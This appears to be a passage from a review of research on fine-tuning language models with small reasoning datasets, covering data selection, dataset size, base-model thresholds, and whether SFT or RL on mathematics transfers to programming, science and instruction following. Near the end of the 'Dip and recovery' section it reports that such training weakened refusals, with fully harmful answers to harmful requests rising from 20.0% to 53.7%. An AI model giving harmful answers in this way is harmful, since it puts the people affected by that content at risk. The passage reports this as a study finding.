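B has the higher average, but A is nearly a copy of one test item and may help a lot with it. With equal weights, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.5, so A counts as closer to the test set.

He and colleagues then trained on the same examples in three orders: nearest first, farthest first and random. Nearest first lowered the test loss fastest and by the most, random order came second, and farthest first did worst. Sorting individual examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks, which suggests that task names are only a rough guide to which examples help.

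The learning rate could also explain part of this. The team's schedule shrank the training steps over the run, so early examples changed the model more than late ones. Nearest-first training therefore gave the most relevant examples the largest steps. Repeating the comparison with a constant rate would show how much the order itself matters.

A further experiment gives better evidence that examples similar to the test set help. One model trained only on the examples farthest from the test set, while another switched from such examples to similar ones halfway through. Their losses followed the same course until around step 950, when the second model reached the similar examples and its loss fell further. The similar data helped even though it came late in training, when the updates were smaller.

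This seems to conflict with Harada and colleagues' finding that similarity between a training set and a benchmark barely predicts the gain. But Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets and used benchmark scores, while He and colleagues compared individual examples and used the loss on reference answers. He and colleagues also included the answers when measuring similarity, so examples with the same answer format would tend to count as close. Nearby examples may therefore help partly by giving the model early practice with the right format.

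Loss can also be a poor guide to the quality of longer answers. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange text rose during training while the model's answers got better, so they chose a checkpoint by hand, between the fifth and tenth pass over the data. A model whose test loss bottoms out after 800 examples may therefore still be improving in ways the loss doesn't capture.

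He and colleagues acknowledge that they used one base model and only a few runs. Results for individual tasks were noisy, with at most five test items per task. When training grouped the data by task, the loss on some test tasks fell suddenly, but for at least one task this drop disappeared when the team drew a different sample of test items. Averages over many tasks are therefore more reliable than any single curve. The method sorts the training data by similarity to the test set, including its answers, so it helps to explain generalisation but can't prepare a model for tasks nobody has specified.

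### A thousand examples or twenty thousand

If a model quickly learns most of what helps it on other tasks, a much larger dataset should add little. Harada and colleagues tested this by training three of their base models, OLMo, Qwen and LLM-jp, on either 1,000 or 20,000 examples. They kept the learning rate constant to isolate the effect of dataset size. The models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate.

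The researchers suggest that training on 20,000 examples can sometimes move a model away from its best state. Their evidence is a map that places models close together when they assign similar probabilities to the same benchmark questions. Models trained on 20,000 examples appear more often near the edge. But a model's position on the map doesn't measure how well it performs, and this type of map can distort distances, so the map is weak evidence of harm.

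The result also seems to contradict the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. The most likely reason for the difference is that Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested on closely matched tasks, while most results in Harada and colleagues' grid concern tasks outside the training data. A model keeps getting better at GSM8K problems as it trains on more of them, but most of what carries over to unrelated tasks may be the habit of answering properly, which takes far fewer examples to learn. That would also explain why general abilities levelled off much sooner than mathematics and code in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

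Models that process images as well as text show a similar pattern. According to *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), SFT on 1,000 to 5,000 reasoning examples beat reinforcement learning on the same amount of data, and SFT on 2,000 examples matched reinforcement learning on 20,000. With 10,000 or more examples, SFT performance levelled off or got slightly worse, while reinforcement learning kept improving.

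The number of examples can understate how much training took place. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens, but a long reasoning trace can run to 5,000 or more, so a thousand such traces can contain five million tokens or more. Developers also train on small datasets many times over, and *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that for long traces, repeating examples can work better than adding new ones.

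### Why the base model matters

The same thousand examples can greatly change one model and have no effect on another. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines the point at which models start to respond. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain level of general ability, and then start to improve, a pattern researchers call emergence.

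Snell and colleagues used checkpoints from the pretraining of OpenLLaMA, a family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured each checkpoint's general ability by its pretraining loss $L$, where lower is better, and described its benchmark score with

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B.$$

$B$ is the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which the model begins to beat guessing, and $A$ sets how fast the score then rises. The researchers tested the checkpoints with a few worked examples in the prompt and again after fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning raised $E$, so weaker models, which have higher loss, could now do better than guessing.

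Suppose $E$ is 1.8 with worked examples and 2.0 after fine-tuning, and that $A$ is 100 points per unit of loss. The effect then depends on the base model:

| Base model's pretraining loss | Above guessing, with worked examples | Above guessing, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 1.9 | 0 points | 10 points |
| 1.7 | 10 points | 30 points |

The middle model seems to gain a new ability from the fine-tuning data, while the weakest model still performs at chance after training on the same data. A small dataset can therefore have a large effect if pretraining has already brought the model close to having the ability.

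More data moved the threshold further. Snell and colleagues described this with

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Because the formula uses the logarithm of $D$, each additional example matters less than the one before. A few hundred examples were often enough to produce a visible shift.

To check the formula, they fitted it to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which still performed at chance without fine-tuning. They then used it to predict the pretraining loss at which stronger models would begin to succeed with only worked examples in the prompt. The predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. For GSM8K and MMLU, the predictions worked for models trained with about four times as much computation as those used to make the prediction, and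 for the other two, about twice as much.

These experiments don't measure transfer, because the researchers tested the models on the same task they trained them on. Some of the gain also has nothing to do with ability. A model can learn to always give the most common answer in GSM8K's training set, which would score 2.6% without solving any problems. But other work also finds that results depend on the base model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models that did better at a task before fine-tuning stayed ahead as the data grew, and that larger models gained more from additional examples.

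Snell and colleagues don't know why the threshold moves. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought anyway, or it might bring out an ability that prompting alone couldn't elicit. One way to find out is to compare the network's circuits before and after fine-tuning.

### Small reasoning datasets

In 2025, two teams applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics. Both took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned it on long solutions written mostly or entirely by stronger reasoning models.

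*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selected 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, keeping problems that strong models often failed and solutions that explained and checked their steps. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with 59,029 questions, used a Gemini model to write a solution to each, and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

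| Study | Examples | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% |

Both AIME gains are large even for a test with 30 questions. But the two studies' "before" scores for the same model differ by ten points, so the gains are not a reliable way to rank the datasets. The most widely quoted figure from LIMO, an improvement of 40.5 points across ten benchmarks, is its lead over a version of the model trained on 100,000 examples from another dataset, NuminaMath. That training had lowered the model's average from 49.9% to 32.3%. LIMO's average gain over the starting model was 22.9 points.

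Ye and colleagues argue that a few hundred examples suffice when pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the model has room to reason at length. To test the role of pretraining, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size as their Qwen2.5 model, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500. Qwen2.5's pretraining included better mathematics and code data, so the result supports their argument, although the gap in final scores includes any lead the newer model had before fine-tuning.

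Selection seems to matter more here than it did for LIMA's data in Harada and colleagues' tests. Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on their 1,000 chosen examples with training on 1,000 random ones from the same pool and on all 59,000. On AIME's 30 questions, the model trained on the random set got 11 right (36.7%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for the chosen set and 16 (53.3%) for the full set. The 95% interval for the full set's advantage over the chosen set runs from −13 to +20 points, so either could be substantially better. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the random set was only 2.4 points behind the chosen one, and most of the improvement over the starting model didn't depend on careful selection.

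An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in s1's training set as correct. The researchers kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Like the reviews with false star ratings and the code with misleading comments, the solutions with wrong answers seem to help because of their form.

Form here includes how a model works through a problem, as well as its tone. After fine-tuning, LIMO's model wrote longer solutions, questioned its own steps and corrected them, which gives it more computation and more chances to catch errors. Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the gain in their own fine-tuned model. They had the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned model. They nevertheless think the ability to reason was already present and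 that training activated it.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026) concludes that fewer than a thousand well-chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, and that adding more can hurt. LIMO and s1 fit this conclusion, but both started with a capable instruction-tuned model, so it is risky to expect the same from a weak base model.

### Is it still only style?

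Comparisons of next-token probabilities between base models and their chat-tuned versions support the style claim for chat. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes the differences as concentrated in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning training may go deeper.

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge", "capability" and "format", which the original hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of information. They ask for the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$:

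$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, a small set of added weights, or compressed training examples with the code to fine-tune on them. Everything in it counts towards its length, but the model and standard software libraries don't. By this definition, adaptation is superficial if the task needs a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

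They found that programs of 151 kilobytes could reach strong performance on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly 90,000 times as much. This definition is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' results, because accuracy can keep rising with more examples while the total added information stays small.

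However, a small amount of information can be more than style. A written explanation of long division takes up a few kilobytes, and someone who learns it can solve problems they couldn't solve before. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the hypothesis precise, but in doing so they changed it from a claim about what kind of thing a model learns in fine-tuning to a claim about how much it learns.

Their results for different stages of training also complicate the idea that fine-tuning contributes little. Pretrained models could reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. These lengths are upper limits because no general method can find the shortest program, so a better search might find shorter programs for the pretrained models.

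## Does training on long mathematical reasoning carry over to other subjects?

Training on long mathematical reasoning can carry over to other subjects, at least when a capable base model trains for long enough on correct solutions. In the most closely documented case, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on mathematics gained 17 points on a programming test and more than 20 on graduate-level science. In an earlier study, the same base model was fine-tuned on solutions from the same teacher model, but it got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. That result seemed to support the popular slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. The two teams trained their models for different lengths of time, which explains part of the conflict, but some of it still has no good explanation.

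### A changed rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules can be changed. In a card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a queen, a 6, a 3 and an ace, (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 works under the training rule, while one solution under the test rule is 12 + 6 × (3 − 1). In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then has to answer with turns such as "slightly right" in the test. In both tasks, the prompt always states the current rule.

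The team gave Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, an initial round of SFT. They then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. These are the results under the changed rule, in percent of games solved for the cards and percent of correct single steps for navigation:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
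|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by a loss of navigation skill. A model that keeps answering "northeast" under a different rule gets nearly every step wrong, even if it can still navigate. Every training example followed one rule, so the model could ignore the rule in the prompt without increasing its loss. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint with too much SFT, the model kept following the training rule and RL couldn't correct it.

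RL also relied on a checker that reported errors and let the model try again. On the text version of the card game, the gain from RL was 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten. RL did not work without SFT, because the base model rambled and its answers earned no usable reward.

New rules for a familiar game are a much smaller change than a new subject. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Chu's training answers contained no long chain of thought. The experiment is good evidence that SFT on a single fixed rule can make a model ignore the prompt, but it has little bearing on long mathematical reasoning.

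### Mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant test. They had Qwen3-32B write solutions to 47,000 mathematics problems and kept the solutions with the right final answer. They then trained one copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on solutions with long thinking, and another copy on solutions written with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode off.

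The RL copy received only the problems and their final answers. For each problem it wrote 16 solutions, and a method called GRPO scored each solution against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

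| Benchmark | Base | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
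| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (commonsense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised all twelve scores. SFT with thinking did nearly as well on AIME and on science but lowered seven scores, including those for programming and instruction following.

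Lost ability can't explain some of those losses. HaluEval questions take a "yes" or "no" answer, so guessing would score around 50%, and a model that scores 2.3% must nearly always fail to give an answer that the grader accepts. The OlympiadBench result is also odd, because OlympiadBench is a mathematics test and the score fell while the AIME score quadrupled.

The way the models generated their answers may partly explain the losses. On six of the benchmarks (OlympiadBench, ACPBench, HeadQA, CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval), Huan and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, and the thinking model's score fell on all but ACPBench. On AIME, MATH500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, they sampled tokens at random, and its score fell only on LiveCodeBench. Always picking the most probable token can trap a model in a loop, and a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has more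 chances to enter one. This doesn't prove that the decoding method caused the losses, because the tests also differ in subject and software.

### The Transferability Index

To summarise results like these in one number, Huan and colleagues proposed the Transferability Index. They sort the benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (GPQA to HeadQA in the table) and non-reasoning tasks (CoQA to HaluEval), and average the relative gains over the $n_g$ benchmarks in each group $g$:

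$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{S_b^{\text{after}}}{S_b^{\text{before}}} - 1\right), \qquad \text{index}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

For the thinking model, the relative gains on other reasoning are +31% for GPQA, −26% for LiveCodeBench, −7% for HeadQA and +541% for ACPBench. They average 135%. The average for mathematics is 157%, so the index is about 86. The published table gives 68.6, which happens to be the model's ACPBench score, so it is probably a copying error. This is the index for other reasoning, recalculated from the published scores:

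| Model | Published | Recalculated | Recalculated without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with thinking | +68.6 | +85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT without thinking | +741.5 | +741.5 | −24.9 |
| RL | +79.6 | +83.9 | +15.0 |

The measured transfer depends mostly on one benchmark, ACPBench. The base model scored only 10.7% on it, which is very low for a multiple-choice test and suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. Any training that fixed the form would produce a relative gain of several hundred percent, and all three kinds of training produced gains of that size. Without ACPBench, the SFT models show either no transfer or negative transfer, while RL still shows some transfer.

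The +741.5 is also high because SFT without thinking raised mathematics by an average of only 18%, and the index divides by that number. A model that learns less mathematics can therefore score higher on "transfer from mathematics". The published non-reasoning indices (−41.2, −250.2 and +29.3) do follow from the scores, but RL's +29.3 also depends on CoQA's low starting score of 10.0%, and would be +4.6 without CoQA. Percentage-point changes on each benchmark are a safer guide than the index.

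Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for more than 20 released reasoning models. Those trained with RL usually had higher values, which they take as a sign that the training method matters more than model size or family. But the comparison is uneven because seven of the nine SFT models in the main list started from an instruction-tuned model, while all the RL models started from base models. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to follow instructions, so it has more ability to lose in further training. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models had nearly the same indices despite different training methods. LIMO, trained with SFT on 817 examples, had indices of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks, and DAPO-Qwen, trained with RL, had 15.8 and −6.8.

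### Dip and recovery

Ren and colleagues suspected that such experiments stop too early. They also used Qwen3-14B-Base, training it on correct solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B had written, with its thinking included. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had improved a lot, but results on other benchmarks were mixed. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 42.2% and GPQA from 41.8% to 44.6%, while IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

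They then trained the model for eight passes of 80 weight updates each, testing it along the way. The scores below are averages over three training seeds.

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 900 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
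| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

(Their main results table gives the base model 44.1% on GPQA instead of 41.8%. The gain is large either way.)

The programming score fell by more than half between the tenth and twentieth updates, but by the end of training it was 17 points above the base model's. The same run would therefore show severe negative transfer if stopped at update 20 and positive transfer if stopped at update 640. Differences between seeds were small compared with these changes.

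Answer length helps to explain the dip. At update 20, answers on MMLU-Pro averaged 27,300 tokens, and the test's limit was 32,768. The model had learned to write at length before it had learned to reach a conclusion, so many answers were probably cut off. Ren and colleagues' interpretation is that the model first imitated the surface of long reasoning and learned the useful habits later. In one geometry problem, the model at update 40 derived an unmanageable equation, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. At update 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

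Answer length and score don't move together exactly. On LiveCodeBench, answers were longest at update 40, when the score had already recovered. At the end of training, correct programming answers contained 6.7 checking phrases, such as "wait" and "let me check", per thousand tokens, compared with 4.0 in wrong answers. But correct answers already contained more of these phrases than wrong ones before training, so this is weak evidence that training made checking useful.

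Training for too long can also lower scores. Sixteen passes over the data did no harm when the learning rate decreased during the run. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. When that constant rate was doubled, nearly all scores fell, including those in mathematics.

The pattern held with another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and in part with other base models. Granite-4.1-8B fell from 7.8% to 0.2% on LiveCodeBench, then rose to 43.8%. Its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and did not recover. InternLM2.5-20B also ended below its starting point on IFEval. Gains in programming and science were more dependable than gains in following instructions. Training also weakened refusals. On 300 harmful requests, the share of fully harmful answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training on solutions that included the thinking, compared with 23.3% after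 training on the same solutions without it.

### The same examples again

More passes also mean more updates, so the benefit of a longer run could come from either. To separate them, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and varied what the model read:

| Benchmark | 20,000 examples, once | 2,500 examples, eight times | 20,000 examples, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
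| LiveCodeBench | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

The left and middle columns cover the same amount of training text, and eight passes over a small set gave better results on all four tests than one pass over a large set. The right column used batches eight times as large, so the model trained on eight times as much text in the same number of updates. More variety in the data still helped.

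*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a larger grid of experiments, with three base models, training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and up to 256 passes over the data. With training fixed at 51,200 updates of one example each, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 11.5% on GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples and 34.0% after 16 passes over 3,200. Qwen3-8B rose from 21.6% to 51.0% in the same comparison. The team had tuned the learning rate on the single-pass run, which should have favoured that run.

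GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and a score of 11.5% again means missing answers. Models trained for a single pass finished only 24% of their answers, even with a limit of 30,000 tokens, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. If the 24% applies to the largest single-pass run, about 70% of its finished answers were correct, compared with about 44% after 32 passes. This doesn't mean that repetition made the reasoning worse, because the questions a model finishes are probably the easier ones. But it does suggest that much of what repetition teaches is how to finish a long answer.

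The researchers could tell when more repetition would stop helping by measuring how often the model's top guess for the next token matched the training text. For Olmo 3, this rose from 76% after one pass to 98% after 16 and 100% after 32, and benchmark scores stopped improving at about the same point. The loss on fresh examples had been rising all along, which would normally be a sign to stop training. Smaller models stopped improving sooner. Qwen3-4B's average score peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

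The training data in that grid mixes mathematics with code, instructions and conversation, so the GPQA gains aren't purely transfer from mathematics. In a smaller test with mathematics alone, 16 passes over 400 examples brought Olmo 3 to between 23% and 29% on GPQA, about the level of guessing. One pass had given less than 5%, so repetition helped there too, but this is little evidence that the model reasoned better in science. MMLU scores, which the team based on the probability the model gave each answer option, fell slightly after any of this training, and less after repetition than after one pass over more data.

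*Through the Valley* (2025) describes a similar dip in mathematics itself. The study fine-tuned instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 long reasoning examples. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, small amounts of data made answers longer and less accurate, and larger amounts brought a recovery, especially in bigger models. Batch sizes grew with the datasets, so every run had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates, and a shortage of updates can't explain the dip. The runs on larger datasets had far more text per update and more varied examples, and either could have produced the recovery.

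### What the solutions contain

Ren and colleagues next kept the training schedule and changed the training data. One dataset kept the same problems and final write-ups but left out the thinking. Another paired the same problems with short solutions written by people, many of which skip steps. A third replaced the problems with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 45, a player might try 7 × 8 − 3, get 53, go back, and find (7 + 8) × 3. The Countdown answers included long thinking from Qwen3-32B, which was full of such attempts.

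| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long thinking | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same write-ups without the thinking | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short solutions written by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long thinking | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown requires only simple arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the AIME score. The most natural explanation is that the model learned to try things, check them and back up, and already knew enough mathematics to use those habits. InternLM2.5-20B, which was much weaker at mathematics before this training, gained almost nothing on AIME from the same data. Chu's card game closely resembles Countdown, so the game itself can't be why SFT failed there.

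Training on short solutions written by people lowered the model's programming score by 17 points. Many earlier studies of SFT used this kind of data, and their negative results may be due more to the data than to the method. Whether the answers are correct doesn't fully explain the difference. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared long traces that ended in correct answers with long traces that ended in wrong ones, and training on the wrong ones worked at least as well in most comparisons. After 16 passes, it gave a score of 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for the correct traces. The wrong traces may have come from harder problems, and they still showed how to work through a problem at length.

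Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, also found that training on ordinary worked solutions hurt performance, this time within mathematics. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on solutions from the MATH training set lowered its score on MATH500 from 30.6% to 23.4%, and on GSM1K, a newer test in the style of GSM8K, from 56.3% to 39.0%. They attribute the drops to the model linking keywords to steps, such as applying the Pythagorean theorem when a problem mentions a "right angle", whether or not the triangle has one.

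The researchers rewrote the same material as theorem statements. Each gives the conditions under which the theorem applies, the role of each object, the conclusion, and a counterexample where the conditions fail. After training on these, the model scored 39.4% on MATH500 and 57.2% on GSM1K. On geometry problems with diagrams, training on text-only theorems raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score from 49.5% to 66.9%, while training on ordinary solutions lowered it to 38.8%. The gains from theorems transferred from text to diagrams, but still within mathematics. The study used small instruction-tuned models and LoRA, so it doesn't directly test how long traces affect a base model.

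Training on long programming traces also improved mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on 20,000 programming problems with long thinking. AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, within six points of the model trained on mathematics, and LiveCodeBench reached 66.9%. IFEval reached 73.7%, higher than after mathematics training. Programming scores dipped first here too, to 16.2% at update 40. On this base model at least, training on long answers in either subject greatly improved the other, whereas the evidence for transfer from short answers was weak and inconsistent in both directions.

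### Smaller models

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 benefited little from eight passes over the same mathematics data. Its score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA. Its answers on AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA still averaged more than 28,000 tokens at the end of training. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check them until it reached the token limit.

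The small model's score rose from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 41.8% to 59.4% on HaluEval, so Ren and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark. But the model clearly hadn't learned to finish its responses. When it trained on the same write-ups without the thinking, its GPQA answers averaged 1,800 tokens and it scored 27.1%, roughly what guessing gives. The 4-billion-parameter version did better, rising from 11.0% to 30.7% on AIME, but it gained only four points on LiveCodeBench.

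To see what the small model had missed, the team compared the probabilities that the trained 1.7- and 14-billion-parameter models gave to 11 of the training solutions. The large model gave much higher probabilities than the small one to words that mark a change of direction, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", and the gap was largest on these words. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the small model being able to copy individual steps and not the decisions between them.

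### Reinforcement learning on equal terms

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, using the same problems, batch size, answer limit and number of updates as for SFT.

| Method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| GRPO | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |

SFT is well ahead, but this comparison can't settle which method transfers better. Huan's RL run reached 55.7% on AIME with the same base model and algorithm, so the GRPO run here was far from the best that RL can do. The two methods were matched on number of updates, but RL uses more compute per update because it has to generate every answer it learns from. Even this weak GRPO run improved programming and science, each by more than AIME, without lowering the IFEval score. SFT also had an advantage unrelated to the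 loss, because its training text came from a larger model that already reasoned well, whereas the RL model learned only from its own attempts.

One hypothesis for why RL disrupts other skills less is that it trains on text the model would already write. Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Token Rollout* by modifying SFT. At each position in a training answer, the model draws 256 guesses for the next token. Correct guesses raise the probability of the right token, and wrong guesses slightly lower their own. If no guess is correct, the right token contributes nothing, so training largely skips tokens the model finds very unlikely. The method beat plain SFT on average programming scores for all five base models, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. This modestly supports the hypothesis and agrees with Harada and colleagues' finding that familiar text makes better training data.

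Their plain SFT runs are useful in their own right. Ming and colleagues trained each model for two passes on 5,000 long mathematics solutions and tested it on stricter versions of two short-function benchmarks:

| Base model | HumanEval+, before and after | MBPP+, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.4 → 57.6 | 50.3 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 → 68.5 | 64.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 → 70.2 | 62.4 → 60.9 |
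| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 → 76.0 | 63.5 → 65.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | 37.8 → 54.2 | 54.2 → 51.0 |

HumanEval+ scores rose by 13 points or more on every model, while MBPP+ scores fell on four of the five. Both benchmarks test the writing of short Python functions, so a real change in programming ability should move both scores in the same direction. The team tested the base models with plain prompts and the fine-tuned models with chat prompts, which may have inflated the HumanEval+ gains. Whether a short training run on mathematics appears to improve coding may depend on which benchmark a researcher uses.

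### Where the studies still disagree

Chu's result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. The model practised one rule, answered without long reasoning, and lost points because it kept using that rule after the rule changed. Ren and colleagues didn't repeat the rule-change test after training on long traces, so long-trace SFT might fail it too.

The conflict between Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues is harder, because their set-ups have so much in common:

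| | Huan and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
| Teacher | Qwen3-32B, correct answers only | Qwen3-32B, correct answers only |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Problems | 47,000 | 20,480 |
| Passes | 1.5 | 8 |
| Updates | about 138 | 640 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 21.9 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 42.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 2.3 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

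Training length explains some of the difference in IFEval, since that score was still ten points down after one pass in Ren's experiment and recovered only later. It doesn't explain the difference in programming, because Ren's model had already gained almost five points on LiveCodeBench after one pass, with fewer updates and less text than Huan's model had. Huan's AIME score of 52.0% would fall between updates 80 and 160 on Ren's curve, where LiveCodeBench stood at 42% to 48% and IFEval at 58% to 62%. Huan's model scored about 20 points lower on both, so it doesn't match any single stage of Ren's run.

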